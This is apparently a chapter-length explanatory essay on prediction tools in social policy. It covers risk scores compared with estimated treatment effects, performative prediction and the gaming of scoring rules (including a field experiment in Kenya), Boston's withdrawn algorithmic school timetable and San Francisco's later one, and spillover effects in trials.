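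*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) discusses a further problem with scores built from past records. The records show what happened to people given the help they received at the time. If earlier students like B had tutoring and graduated, a model fitted to those records will rate B as safe, and a school that trusts the score may stop the tutoring that kept such students safe. Designers can address this by predicting the outcome separately with and without the help, but they more often pool all the records.

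Liu and colleagues also see two good reasons to rank by risk. First, a school may think it owes the most to whoever is worst off, even if the help achieves less. They ask only that an institution with this aim state it openly, along with what it gives up. Second, a risk score needs only ordinary records, while the effect of help is much harder to estimate.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. Each year it used more than 40 facts about pupils in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income and features of their school, to estimate each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Counsellors used the results mainly to decide which new ninth-graders needed attention. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils.

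The system sorted students well. Nearly 97 per cent of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of the moderate-risk group and just under 70 per cent of the high-risk group. Perdomo and colleagues contrast this with the disappointing results of the Fragile Families Challenge, but the two are compatible, because a score can separate groups usefully and still be a poor guide to which members of a group will drop out. Most students labelled high-risk still graduated on time, and a rough calculation from these percentages gives the three labels an $R^2$ of only about 0.12.

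The sorting also differed by race. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 per cent, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school working up from the lowest score would have reached the White students first, although the two groups were equally at risk.

To find out whether the labels helped anyone, the researchers compared students just on either side of the system's cut-off between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels. These students are otherwise almost alike, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off is probably an effect of the label. The researchers estimated a rise of about five percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12, so the effect may have been substantial or there may have been none. The estimate covers only students near the cut-off and does not apply to those at the very highest risk.

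The researchers then compared the individual scores with a much cruder method. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average test scores. Among the 11 per cent of students each model rated most at risk, 61 per cent graduated in the first model's group and 68 per cent in the second's, so both groups had plenty of room to benefit from help. If help raised any student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, choosing students with either model would produce roughly 360 more graduates in a year group of 65,000.

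This conclusion depends on the help working equally well in both groups, which nobody has measured. If the help instead removed a fixed share of each student's risk, choosing students by individual score would prevent about a fifth more dropouts, because 39 per cent of the students chosen that way fail to graduate on time, compared with 32 per cent of those chosen by school. But choosing by school might prevent more dropouts, because those students had better attendance and test scores and so may have been easier to help.

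A school-level rule passes over struggling students in successful districts, but it allows remedies that can't be given to a single student, such as smaller classes. Five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Juan Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach is "much more actionable". He and his colleagues warn against applying the result to places that may be very different socially and geographically, such as New York City.

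Early warnings can do more when they come with substantial help. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. That figure is the effect of the whole programme, including the advisers, so it can't show how much the predictions contributed.

### Testing the two rankings

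Randomised trials make it possible to compare the rankings directly. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) used two trials at the City University of New York of text and email reminders to renew financial aid applications. In the 2017 trial, about half of 25,167 students got the reminders, which raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 per cent.

The researchers asked what would have happened if the college had been able to remind only some of the students. They estimated each student's treatment effect with a causal forest. This method builds thousands of decision trees, each splitting the students into groups whose responses to the reminders differ as much as possible. For a new student, it compares the reminded and unreminded students who most often landed in the same group as that student. The researchers judged each ranking on students they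 had not used to build it. Because reminders were assigned at random, they could work out, without running a new trial, how each ranking would have performed.

Reminding the half of students with the highest estimated effects would have achieved about 68 per cent of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50 per cent for a random half. Starting with the students least likely to apply, which is the usual way to use a risk score, did very badly. Starting with those most likely to apply worked well, and starting with those in the middle worked best. A text message may be enough for a student who is close to filling in the form, but it does little for one who has left college. Students who had dropped out by the time the messages went out did respond less.

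A trial of text messages can't show who should get a tutor or a social worker, and the neediest may well gain most from that kind of help. But a study of more substantial aid supports the same conclusion as the trial. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) compared giving a charity's cash grants in Kenya to the poorest households with giving them to the households where the money would make the most difference. By standard measures of welfare, choosing by poverty alone was the worse policy unless the planner had an extreme preference for redistribution.

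So a tool can estimate effects as well as risks, and the example of students A and B counts only against tools that estimate risks alone. It isn't clear that a counsellor can estimate effects better, because she sees what happened to the students she helped but never what would have happened to them without her. She therefore gets little feedback on who benefits.

Effects are hard to estimate because both options must have been tried on every relevant kind of person, and the choice between them must not have depended on anything missing from the records. Randomisation meets the second condition, but ordinary casework often does not, because officials act on things they notice and never write down. The estimates also need a lot of data. Even with 25,000 students, the causal forest's estimates were noisy, and Athey and colleagues got better results from a simple model that assumed the reminders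 multiplied everyone's odds of applying by the same amount. A single school could not learn much this way about its own tutoring, though it might use results from elsewhere. Some researchers now use language models to forecast treatment effects where no trial exists.

### Decisions that need only a forecast

Some choices can be made without estimating their effect on the outcome, and Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that these are an important class of policy decisions. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so someone deciding whether to take one needs to know whether it will rain, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing brings rain.

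Let the payoff $\pi$ depend on an action $a$ and an outcome $Y$. The value of doing slightly more of the action is

$$\frac{d\pi}{da}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{dY}{da}$$

The first term is how useful the action is given the outcome, and calculating it requires a forecast of $Y$. The second term includes the effect of the action on the outcome. For the umbrella, $dY/da$ is zero, so a forecast is enough if the person knows how much they mind getting wet. A rain dance is useful only if it affects the rain, which is captured in the second term. Many social decisions are partly like the umbrella decision. For example, a hip replacement involves months of painful recovery before the patient benefits, so whether a frail patient should have one depends a good deal on how long she is likely to live.

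A forecast can also be enough when the action prevents the outcome almost entirely, as jail does with missed court dates. In the notation used for the two students, the risk with the action is then close to zero, so $\tau(x)$ is almost equal to $r(x)$ and the two rankings coincide. This is why a pure forecast could do so well in the New York bail study. The match holds only for the harm the judge wants to prevent. Jail may also make the defendant lose a job or become more likely to offend later, and a forecast of missed court dates does not measure those effects.

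American courts also use the same risk scores to choose defendants for supervised release, which ranges from an electronic tag to regular meetings with a counsellor. But a defendant's risk does not show how much supervision would help them. Liu and colleagues describe the evidence for supervision as mixed. It may help some people get to court, while for others closer monitoring mainly leads to more recorded breaches of the conditions. Some official guidance nonetheless reserves places for the people least likely to succeed, which is the most effective use of those places only if these people also benefit most from supervision.

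## When people change their behaviour in response to the decision

A risk score is fitted to how people behaved before anyone used it to make decisions about them. Their behaviour may change once an institution starts using the score. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default. The high rate then makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. Wisconsin wanted its dropout warnings to be performative, since a counsellor who acts on a warning is trying to keep the student from dropping out.

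### Gaming, avoidance and self-fulfilling forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his best-known example, a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, as when drivers hear a warning of heavy traffic and take another road.

People may also change what a rule measures without changing what it is supposed to track. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Indonesia, where a census began to ask about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people understated their ownership of them by 16 per cent to look poorer.

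The psychologist Donald Campbell argued that relying heavily on a measure can corrupt the process it is supposed to monitor, an idea now known as Campbell's law. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that determined who was eligible for a welfare programme. According to a study that Björkegren and colleagues cite, the resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. There were also stories of families hiding possessions and lending one another children.

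The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data depend partly on the policies in force at the time, so they may break down when the policy changes. For example, high inflation had often gone together with low unemployment. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect higher prices and build them into wages, and the extra jobs will disappear.

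Some changes in behaviour are welcome. An exam may lead students to learn the subject, and people surveyed in Kenya and Tanzania said one of their main reasons for saving in mobile accounts was the hope of qualifying for a larger loan. Such saving may leave a credit score as accurate as before, because savings help a borrower repay. But a family that hides its television looks poorer without being poorer, so its score becomes less accurate.

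### Published forecasts that come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves by influencing the events they predict, according to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023). If he was right, nobody could reliably forecast social events in public, with or without a computer.

Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may draw voters towards the leader or towards the underdog. They reasoned that a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction before publishing. Let $g(f)$ be the result that follows when the forecaster publishes $f$. The forecast comes true if

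$$g(f)=f$$

Suppose a city forecasts the share of drivers who will use a certain road, and the actual share is

$$g(f)=0.8-0.6f$$

If the city publishes a forecast of 0.8, many drivers stay away and the actual share is 0.32. If it publishes 0.5, the actual share is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the forecast is correct.

A forecast like this exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast produces only a small change in the result. Because a share must lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the result and the forecast, $g(f)-f$, can't be negative when the forecast is 0 or positive when it is 1. The gap also changes continuously, so it must equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 1. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used.

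The city may not know the formula, but it can try to find the correct forecast by publishing each day's actual share as the next day's forecast. Whether this works depends on how strongly drivers react to the forecast. The table compares the first road with a second road where the actual share is $1.1-1.2f$. The correct forecast is 0.5 for both.

| Day | Forecast when the share is 0.8 − 0.6f | Forecast when the share is 1.1 − 1.2f |
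|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

On the first road, each error is 60 per cent as large as the one before, so the forecasts settle at 0.5. On the second, each error is 20 per cent larger than the one before. By the tenth day the city forecasts an empty road and every driver turns up. From then on, its forecasts alternate between no drivers and all of them. If the city instead moves only halfway from its last forecast towards the actual share each day, the second road's forecasts also settle, going from 0.60 to 0.49 to 0.501.

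A forecast can come true and still affect the result. Suppose a candidate would win 45 per cent of the vote if no poll were published, and that publishing a poll lowers the candidate's share by a fifth of the gap between the forecast and 50 per cent. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 45 per cent, the candidate wins 44. A forecast of 43.75 per cent would come true, but publishing it would lower the candidate's share by 1.25 points.

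### What a forecaster needs to know

The 1954 result guarantees that a correct forecast exists but gives no way to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. If drivers trust the city less than it assumes, its published number will be wrong. He also describes the economist Rothschild's 1964 work on the market for a farm product, where perfect public forecasts let the price settle but imperfect ones keep it from ever reaching equilibrium.

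In some cases people's own learning makes up for what the forecaster doesn't know. Palacio-Vera models a population of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If a group contains enough hermits and people revise their expectations after each mistake, the forecaster can make a correct public forecast without knowing how many people believe it, provided that a correct private forecast was possible. Among trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if it had no basis.

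Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports an argument that real reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. This seems too strong for a large crowd. If some drivers avoid the road at a forecast of 0.4, others at 0.45 and others at 0.6, the number of drivers on the road falls gradually as the forecast rises, even though each driver makes a yes-or-no choice.

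The objection is stronger when everyone has the same threshold. Suppose all drivers stay away if the forecast is above 0.5 and all of them come otherwise. The road is then full after any forecast of 0.5 or less and empty after any higher one, so no forecast is correct. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, use an equivalent example and point out that public bodies often create similar jumps in outcomes by acting on a cut-off. They cite Wisconsin's high-risk label as a real case, though the estimate of the jump there was very uncertain.

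Even without a cut-off, there may be no correct forecast when the forecaster's data vary. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a market under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

So Morgenstern was wrong that reactions necessarily falsify a forecast, but that doesn't mean a correct one is always available. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies forecasting problems by how much the forecaster knows about people's reactions. At one extreme, the forecaster can calculate the correct forecast in advance, as in the first road example. At the other, the forecaster can only publish a forecast and observe what happens.

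### Retraining a model on data it has changed

Perdomo and colleagues extended the idea from a single forecast to a model that makes predictions about many people. Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, and let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when an institution uses that model. If $\ell(Z;\theta)$ is the model's loss, or error, on a case $Z$, its performative risk is

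$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=E_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Performative risk is a model's average error on the cases it helps to bring about. An ordinary accuracy test uses past cases, which the new model could not have affected.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest error on the data it brings about, so that retraining on those data would return the same model:

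$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\,E_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

A stable model is not necessarily optimal, because retraining fits the model to the current data without accounting for how a different model would have changed that data.

Institutions commonly deal with changing behaviour by retraining on recent cases, as the city did with its road forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

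$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data can shift for a given change in the model's weights. $\beta$ is a limit on how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. For a single forecast judged by squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so the condition is that $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. The first road has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 and the second 1.2, which is why updating worked on the first and failed on the second. The researchers also showed that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never settles.

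Convergence is not always good news. Imagine a forecaster who publishes a probability $f$ that a bank will fail, where the rumour affects depositors so strongly that the true probability becomes $0.1+0.8f$. Repeated updating converges to 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated, because the bank then fails half the time. But the expected squared error is

$$\mathrm{PR}(f)=0.1+0.6f-0.6f^2$$

This is 0.25 at $f=0.5$, the highest value it can take. If the forecaster publishes 0 instead, the bank fails only 10 per cent of the time and the expected error is 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows more generally that retraining may converge to the stable model with the worst performative risk. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo shows that the same is possible for predictions that meet a much stricter test of calibration.

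Switching from stability to optimality doesn't remove the difficulty. In the bank example, publishing 1 also gives an expected error of 0.10, because the bank then fails 90 per cent of the time. The two forecasts are equally accurate, so an institution that chose on accuracy alone would have no reason to prefer the one that keeps banks open.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under their conditions on the loss, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly people react to the model. So if people barely react, retraining ends up close to the best available model.

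### Results from 2025 and 2026

Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard when reactions are strong enough that $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ exceeds 1, as Farina and Perdomo report. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general way to find one. The finding makes the weakness of the 1954 result more precise.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the institution choose at random among several models. Suppose it has used models $\theta_1$ to $\theta_T$ over $T$ rounds. Its regret is the total error of those models minus the total error of whichever single model would have done best on the same data. Many standard training methods keep regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo proved that choosing at random among the $T$ models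 is then stable to within

$$\frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{T}$$

The proof needs no assumption about how people react. It covers sudden jumps at a cut-off, several institutions making predictions about the same people, and people responding to the whole history of past models.

The guarantee still covers only stability. On the road where every driver has the same threshold, the city could choose at random between forecasts of 0.50 and 0.51. Over many days the road would be full about half the time and empty the rest, and no single forecast would have done noticeably better on that record. Yet each day's forecast would be off by about half of all drivers, which is the best any forecast could do on this road. Random choice would also be awkward for a welfare office, which would have to tell some families that they were turned down by a model that was not used for their neighbours.

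Other researchers have modified how models are retrained. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews two kinds of methods. Some combine the results of several earlier rounds, which can speed up convergence. Others prevent a model from improving its average performance at the expense of underrepresented groups. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) extends the stability results to retraining language models.

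All of this work treats people's reactions as a given pattern in the data. Researchers can instead model why people react. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes performative prediction, which assumes that reactions change smoothly as the rule changes, from models that specify what people want. The second approach requires more knowledge, but an institution can use it to predict how people would respond to a rule it has never tried.

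### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested this approach with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their later paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), explains that many Kenyan lenders base credit scores on how applicants use their phones, and that people try to manipulate the scores. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day.

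The researchers could not legally issue loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid weekly rewards. In some weeks the reward was not tied to behaviour, and in others it depended on one randomly chosen behaviour. One offer, mentioned in the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, was 3 Kenyan shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text message sent in the evening. The researchers used the weeks with behaviour-based rewards to measure how hard each behaviour was to change.

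The model assumes that a person gains $\beta$ for each additional call or text, and that moving away from their usual level $x_0$ has a cost that rises with the square of the change. They therefore choose $x$ to maximise

$$\beta x-\tfrac{1}{2}c(x-x_0)^2$$

The solution is $x=x_0+\beta/c$, where $x_0$ is the level of the behaviour without a reward, $\beta$ is the reward, and a larger $c$ means that the behaviour is harder to change. The estimated $c$ was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent per text or call would produce about 29 more texts a week but only two more calls.

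If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the institution could simply subtract it from every score. The damage comes from differences between people. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. A high score may therefore indicate the trait that the institution wants to reward, or just skill at gaming. The adjusted rule takes this into account by choosing its weights to fit the behaviour expected after people learn the rule:

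$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\;E\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta(x_0+\beta/c)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ is the payment the person ought to receive and $\alpha$ is a constant. In practice, this usually means putting less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake.

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them to either an ordinary rule, fitted by the LASSO method used for the Colorado score, or the adjusted rule. They also randomised whether participants saw the formula. The table shows the typical error in payments, averaged over all traits.

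| Rule | No reward for changing behaviour | Reward, formula hidden | Reward, formula shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

The adjusted rule did slightly worse than the ordinary one when people had not changed their behaviour, as expected, because it gives up some accuracy there to withstand gaming. When participants could see the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the ordinary rule's. Publishing the ordinary formula raised its error by 23 per cent, but an institution that switched to the adjusted rule when it published would see an increase of only 9 per cent. This weakens the case for keeping formulas secret, as SCHUFA did.

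Participants who did not see the formula were poor at guessing it. Only 39 per cent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75 per cent among those who saw it. Secrecy therefore protected the rule, at least for a few weeks. Lenders who rely on secrecy usually also retrain their rules. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, however, the retrained rule performed nearly as well as the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For one of the two simulated traits, it ended up less accurate than a rule that was never retrained.

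The experiment has important limits. Phone use predicted the traits poorly even before anyone tried to game the rules, with an $R^2$ of about 0.03 for income and for intelligence. The adjusted rule's advantage was clear only across all the traits together; for income alone it could have been chance. The model also overestimated the harm from gaming, predicting an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rule when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction of $4.02 for the adjusted rule was close. Each rule used at most three behaviours, and a lender with hundreds of variables and larger sums at stake would face a harder problem.

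### What the mathematics grants each side

Opponents of replacing human judgement with AI are right that records alone are not enough. Data collected before a rule existed can't show how people will respond to it, however many cases the data covers, and low error on past cases doesn't guarantee low error once the rule is in force. In Kenya, knowledge of how people would respond came from weeks of randomised rewards and a theory of what they wanted. When forecasts are self-fulfilling, more than one result is possible, and somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than accuracy, even if people's reactions are fully known.

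People's reactions don't make prediction impossible, and a tool can take them into account. The equations also apply to any forecaster, including a human one. If a judge becomes known for releasing defendants who have a job offer, defendants will arrive with job offers, whether or not the judge uses software. An official may notice a suspicious run of identical letters before a model that nobody has retrained detects it. But people can't reliably predict how others will respond either. When Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of the centre that ran the experiment, how easily Kenyans would change various phone habits, the correlation between their answers and the measured costs of changing those habits was only 0.30.

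The theorems are more useful when a decision recurs often. A lender makes thousands of similar decisions a month, so it can experiment, observe the response and adjust. A school district that redesigns its timetable gets only one response, which may include a protest that ends the plan. The theorems offer little help there unless the district can learn about likely reactions in another way, such as by asking families beforehand or studying districts that have made a similar change.

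## Decisions whose effects spread to other people

On 6 December 2017, the Boston School Committee, which governs the city's public schools, approved a new timetable that an algorithm had helped to produce. The superintendent withdrew it on 22 December, after two weeks of protest. Many of the objections concerned spillovers, the effects of a decision on people other than its subjects. The timetable was meant to set pupils' school hours, but it would also have changed the daily schedules of parents, siblings, nurses and sports coaches.

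### Bus routes and start times in Boston

Boston lets parents choose from about ten schools, some of them far from home, so its bus routes are long and complicated. Route Fifty reports that the district spent around $2,000 per pupil a year on transport, more than any other in the country, and that ten employees spent thousands of hours drawing the routes by hand. The district held a competition to find a better method. Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), won it with his doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

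*Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes an algorithm that assigns pupils to stops, joins the stops into routes and decides which bus runs which routes. Much of the saving comes from planning all the schools together, because a route that looks wasteful for one school may leave the bus in the right place for the next. In about 30 minutes the algorithm produced routes 20 per cent more efficient than the hand-drawn ones. The paper reports that the district used it to cut the bus fleet by 7 per cent in the summer of 2017. A district manager said that neither the rides nor the walks to the stop became longer. Staff still adjust the routes by hand during the year.

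The team then built a second model to choose start times. In a district survey, the most popular times were between 8 and 8:30 a.m., but *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) explains that schools can't all open then because each bus serves several schools in turn. A common start time would need far more buses, and moving one school's bell changes the routes of others. Officials wanted later starts for teenagers, because early starts harm their sleep, and earlier finishes for young children, so they could get home before dark. They also wanted to protect pupils with medical needs, reduce costs and share out the good times more fairly. About 30 per cent of Black students started before 8 a.m., compared with 10 per cent of white students.

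The plan would have met most of these aims much better than the existing timetable. It would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8 a.m. from 74 to 6 per cent and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 per cent, while saving $12 million a year. About 54 per cent of students in each major racial group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing timetable, the highest share in any group was 39 per cent, among white students.

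But the plan also changed the start time at about 85 per cent of schools, with a median change of one hour. Seventeen schools, most of them for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier.

### What the families knew

The Henderson School in Dorchester teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other pupils. The plan moved its opening from 8:30 to 7:15 a.m., although the district had promised exceptions for such schools. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes a three-year-old there who takes her breakfast slowly overnight through a feeding tube and travels with a nurse. Her family needs almost two hours to get out of the house. At another school, dismissal moved from 4:10 to 1:55 p.m. A father whose wife also worked said their five-year-old might have to spend 11 hours a day at school, and families like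 his would pay thousands of dollars more for after-school care.

Sports coaches could not start practice earlier because they had other jobs. Some families with children at several schools faced three different bus schedules. Paul Reville, a former state education secretary, told WGBH in *Boston Public School Parents Unhappy About New Start Times* (2017) that a school is also a daycare centre. Other families, especially those with teenagers, were delighted.

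MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* reports that the proposal did not consider whether parents could get to work on time or manage several children's schedules. So the model tracked how schools affect one another through shared buses in more detail than any person could, but it left out the links created by households with children at different schools.

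The district could have supplied some of the missing facts. It enrols the children, so it presumably had records of siblings at different schools. Its survey had drawn more than 10,000 responses, and most people at the Henderson, as elsewhere, had asked for a start between 8 and 8:30 a.m. Only the households knew other facts, such as when a parent's shift began or which mornings a nurse was free.

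### Whose mistake it was

On the day the superintendent withdrew the plan, the Boston Globe published "Don't blame the algorithm for doing what Boston school officials asked", by Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. Martin takes a similar view of his own work. He told MuckRock that an algorithm "cannot choose your policy" but can narrow the options to good ones.

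Ito later had second thoughts, though not about the algorithm. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls the researchers showing him a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all were white, though only about 15 per cent of the school system's families are white. He came to think the plan was better for most people, and that the public would have agreed if it had understood the aims. The law professor Ellen Goodman is less sure. In *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, published in The Regulatory Review, she notes that the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, also opposed the plan, because poorer parents have less freedom to rearrange their work. She thinks too many families might have rejected the change however well officials explained it.

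Blaming the officials is mostly right. The team could have told the model to limit the size of the changes or rule out the earliest finishing times. As Goodman points out, more stability would have meant less equality between groups, so somebody had to decide how much disruption a fairer timetable was worth. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, the superintendent wrote that the shifts had disrupted families more "than we intended", which suggests that nobody had made that decision knowingly.

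This makes Boston weak evidence about whether AI can replace human judgement, because the algorithm was a decision aid. People set its objective, held 17 community meetings and voted unanimously for the result. They had all the discretion that critics of automation ask for, and still failed to foresee the reaction. The meetings had not told families what would happen to their own school, and once the list was out, the district offered no way to have a single school's time reconsidered. Goodman suggests building such models so that they can show how one neighbourhood's request would burden everyone else.

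### San Francisco's second attempt

Delarue and Martin got another chance in December 2020, when San Francisco's school district asked for help. A new California law required later starts for older pupils by 2022. Delarue told UVA Darden, his business school, that they wanted schedules that were "good enough" rather than the best. Working with Zhen Lian, they deliberately gave up some precision by replacing the detailed bus model with a rough estimate of transport costs. They narrowed more than a septillion possible timetables to a few thousand reasonable ones. Officials could then add requirements by ticking boxes in a spreadsheet and see which timetables still met them.

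| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a schedule | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Schools with a new start time | About 85% | About 60% |
| Size of the changes | Median of one hour | An hour or more at 15 schools |
| Estimated saving per year | $12 million | Nearly $5.5 million |
| Result | Withdrawn after 16 days | In force from August 2021 |

The figures for San Francisco's changes come from the school district's announcement, in which the district put the saving at only about $3 million (SFUSD, 2021). The higher estimate comes from the researchers.

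It isn't clear how much say families had. A later paper that Martin co-wrote lists parents among the tools' users, but UVA Darden and the abstract of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the project's main study, mention only policymakers. The district surveyed elementary-school families and staff in spring 2022, after most of a school year on the new times. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority approved.

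Approval was mild. In *Surprise?*, Patel (2023) analysed 6,304 responses and found an average satisfaction of 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Parents whose school had their first-choice time averaged 4.09, those with their second choice 2.73 and those with their third 1.84. African American families averaged 2.98, just below neutral. San Francisco's timetable also left some families dissatisfied, but they did not stop it.

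The new method may have helped, since officials who can see the disruption a schedule causes are more likely to choose a less disruptive one. But the law had already settled whether teenagers would start later. The pandemic had also closed the schools, so families had not followed their old timetable for over a year and had less of a routine to lose. One success under those conditions can't show that the method would have worked in Boston.

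### Why a small trial can miss a spillover

Neither city could try its timetable on a few families first. Many other policies allow a small trial, but the results may be misleading if people affect one another.

The usual definition of a treatment effect assumes that help given to other people does not matter. If it does matter, 20 people can be divided into helped and unhelped in $2^{20}$ ways, or about a million, and each person might have a different result under every one. Researchers often simplify by assuming that only the share of people who get help matters. Suppose the help is job counselling. Let $m_1(p)$ be the proportion of counselled people who find work when a share $p$ of job seekers gets counselling, and $m_0(p)$ the proportion of the others. An ordinary trial measures

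$$m_1(p)-m_0(p)$$

but the town as a whole gains

$$p\,m_1(p)+(1-p)\,m_0(p)-m_0(0)$$

These can differ widely. Suppose a town has 1,000 job seekers and 200 vacancies. Counselling makes a person 1.5 times as likely to be hired as someone without it, but creates no jobs.

| People counselled | Hired with counselling | Hired without | Difference | Total hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% | – | 200 |
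| 10 | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10 points | 200 |
| 500 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 8 points | 200 |
| 1,000 | 20.0% | – | – | 200 |

A trial of counselling for ten people would show a gain of ten percentage points. Everyone else's chance would fall by only 0.1 points, which no trial of that size could detect. If the town then counselled everybody, nothing would improve. Vaccine trials can instead understate the benefit, because vaccinated people also protect their unvaccinated neighbours.

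Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and three colleagues measured this displacement in an experiment in France, published in 2013 as *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* They studied a programme that offered intensive job-search help to unemployed young people with higher education. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 groups of five similar markets. Within each group, they randomly assigned the markets to offer the programme to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers, with one market at each level. They then randomly selected the individuals within each market.

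The draw between markets reveals the spillover because it allows people who missed out in a town where half got help to be compared with people in a town where nobody did. After eight months, the people offered help were significantly more likely to have a stable job than those in the same towns who were not. But part of this gain came at the expense of the people without help, who did worse than job seekers in towns with no programme. This displacement was strongest where jobs were scarce and where graduates competed mainly with one another. The gains also faded with time, and the researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

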